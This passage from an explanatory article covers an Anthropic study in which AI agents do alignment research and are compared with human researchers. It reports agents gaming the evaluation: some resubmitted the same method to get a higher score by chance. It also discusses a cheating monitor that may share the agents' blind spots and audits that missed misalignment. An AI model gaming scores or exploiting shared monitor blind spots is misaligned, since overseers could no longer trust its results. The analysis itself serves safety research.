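The ordinary average would be 57%. The geometric mean penalises a method that does poorly on one of the tests, and it falls to zero if the model's progress on any test is zero.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had no information about, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They usually still worked when tested with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

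For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general ability.

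Some of the comparisons exaggerate the difference. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, and the human proposals closed 20% on average. But Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which suggests that this proposal closed around two-thirds of the gap. The agents could see their results and try again, while the humans got one attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scores. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the contest as a direct comparison.

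Their test of human guidance was fairer. They gave 30 runs a human idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. So on this kind of problem, an experienced researcher's idea gave no detectable benefit. But the agents depended on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique, and when Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. They ran each version only once, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

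The last experiment was closer to real development. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. The trained model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 examples. Access to models determines who can study a question like this, and only Anthropic could have run the experiment because nobody else had the early version.

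Chen and colleagues also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result. Anthropic sells Claude and has an interest in this kind of success, but it has published the code, so others can check the work. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had reported that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

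### What the agents leave for people to judge

All of these results depend on what people chose to count when they designed the tests, and that choice matters as much here as it did for the shop's hundred apples. In the study, deception means stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false. A model that told a user only the evidence for one side would not count as deceptive. Petri's more open conversations might catch some of this one-sidedness, but an agent that trains a model against the narrower tests has no reason to fix it.

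Existing tests can also miss serious failures. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", and called the subject "unsettled science". An automated researcher can't improve scores on a test that doesn't exist yet, and Chen and colleagues list unknown failures among the main ways their approach could fail. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

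Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, argue that automation could make such problems worse even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research. Much of alignment consists of judgments that lack a clear standard and that people often get wrong, such as whether we can learn anything about a much more capable model from an experiment on a small one. Agents learn from human approval, so their remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that human reviewers miss. The agents may also make mistakes that no person would, and produce more research than anyone can read carefully.

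Their other worry is about how evidence adds up. Suppose ten papers each make it twice as likely that a new system is safe. If they are independent, someone who starts at even odds ends at 1,024 to 1. Now suppose all ten rely on one assumption about how AI systems work, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false the papers would look equally reassuring whether or not the system was safe. The odds become

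1 / (0.9 / 1,024 + 0.1) ≈ 9.9

or about 10 to 1. The chance that the system is unsafe has gone from about 0.1% to about 9%, though nobody made a mistake in any of the ten papers. Agents built on the same model are particularly likely to share assumptions. The monitor that checked for cheating in Anthropic's study was also Opus 4.8, so it may have had some of the same blind spots as the agents it was watching.

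Automation therefore seems to reduce the need for people who try known methods on problems that someone has already measured. An agent in Anthropic's study cost roughly $4 an hour to run, not counting the computers that trained the models, and the human researchers received $150. But automation increases the value of people who can tell whether a test measures the right thing, or whether ten reassuring papers are independent evidence. There may be fewer of these people than there are researchers now, and each would influence more of the work. If they all protected the same belief, it could do more damage than it does today. Bowkis and colleagues list reviewers' shared biases as one reason errors may be correlated.

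Training people with good research judgment could also become harder. Newcomers usually develop judgment by running small experiments and finding out why they fail, and these are the experiments that AI agents now do most easily. But a student with an agent could run a hundred of them in a month and might learn faster. Nobody has followed trainees for long enough to know whether agents help or hinder their training.

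None of this shows that people must be free to question social taboos to judge research well. Someone could evaluate safety tests brilliantly and have conventional opinions about everything else. A method suggested by Bowkis and colleagues could be used to test the connection. One team hides errors in a collection of research papers, and another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. Half of the errors could lead to conclusions that the field likes and half to conclusions that it dislikes, with both kinds equally hard to spot. If reviewers caught 70% of the unwelcome errors and only 40% of the welcome ones, the critics would have evidence that the field's beliefs weaken the judgment that automated research most depends on. If reviewers caught both kinds equally often, the critics would have to explain why the beliefs they say distort everyone's reasoning had no effect on this task.
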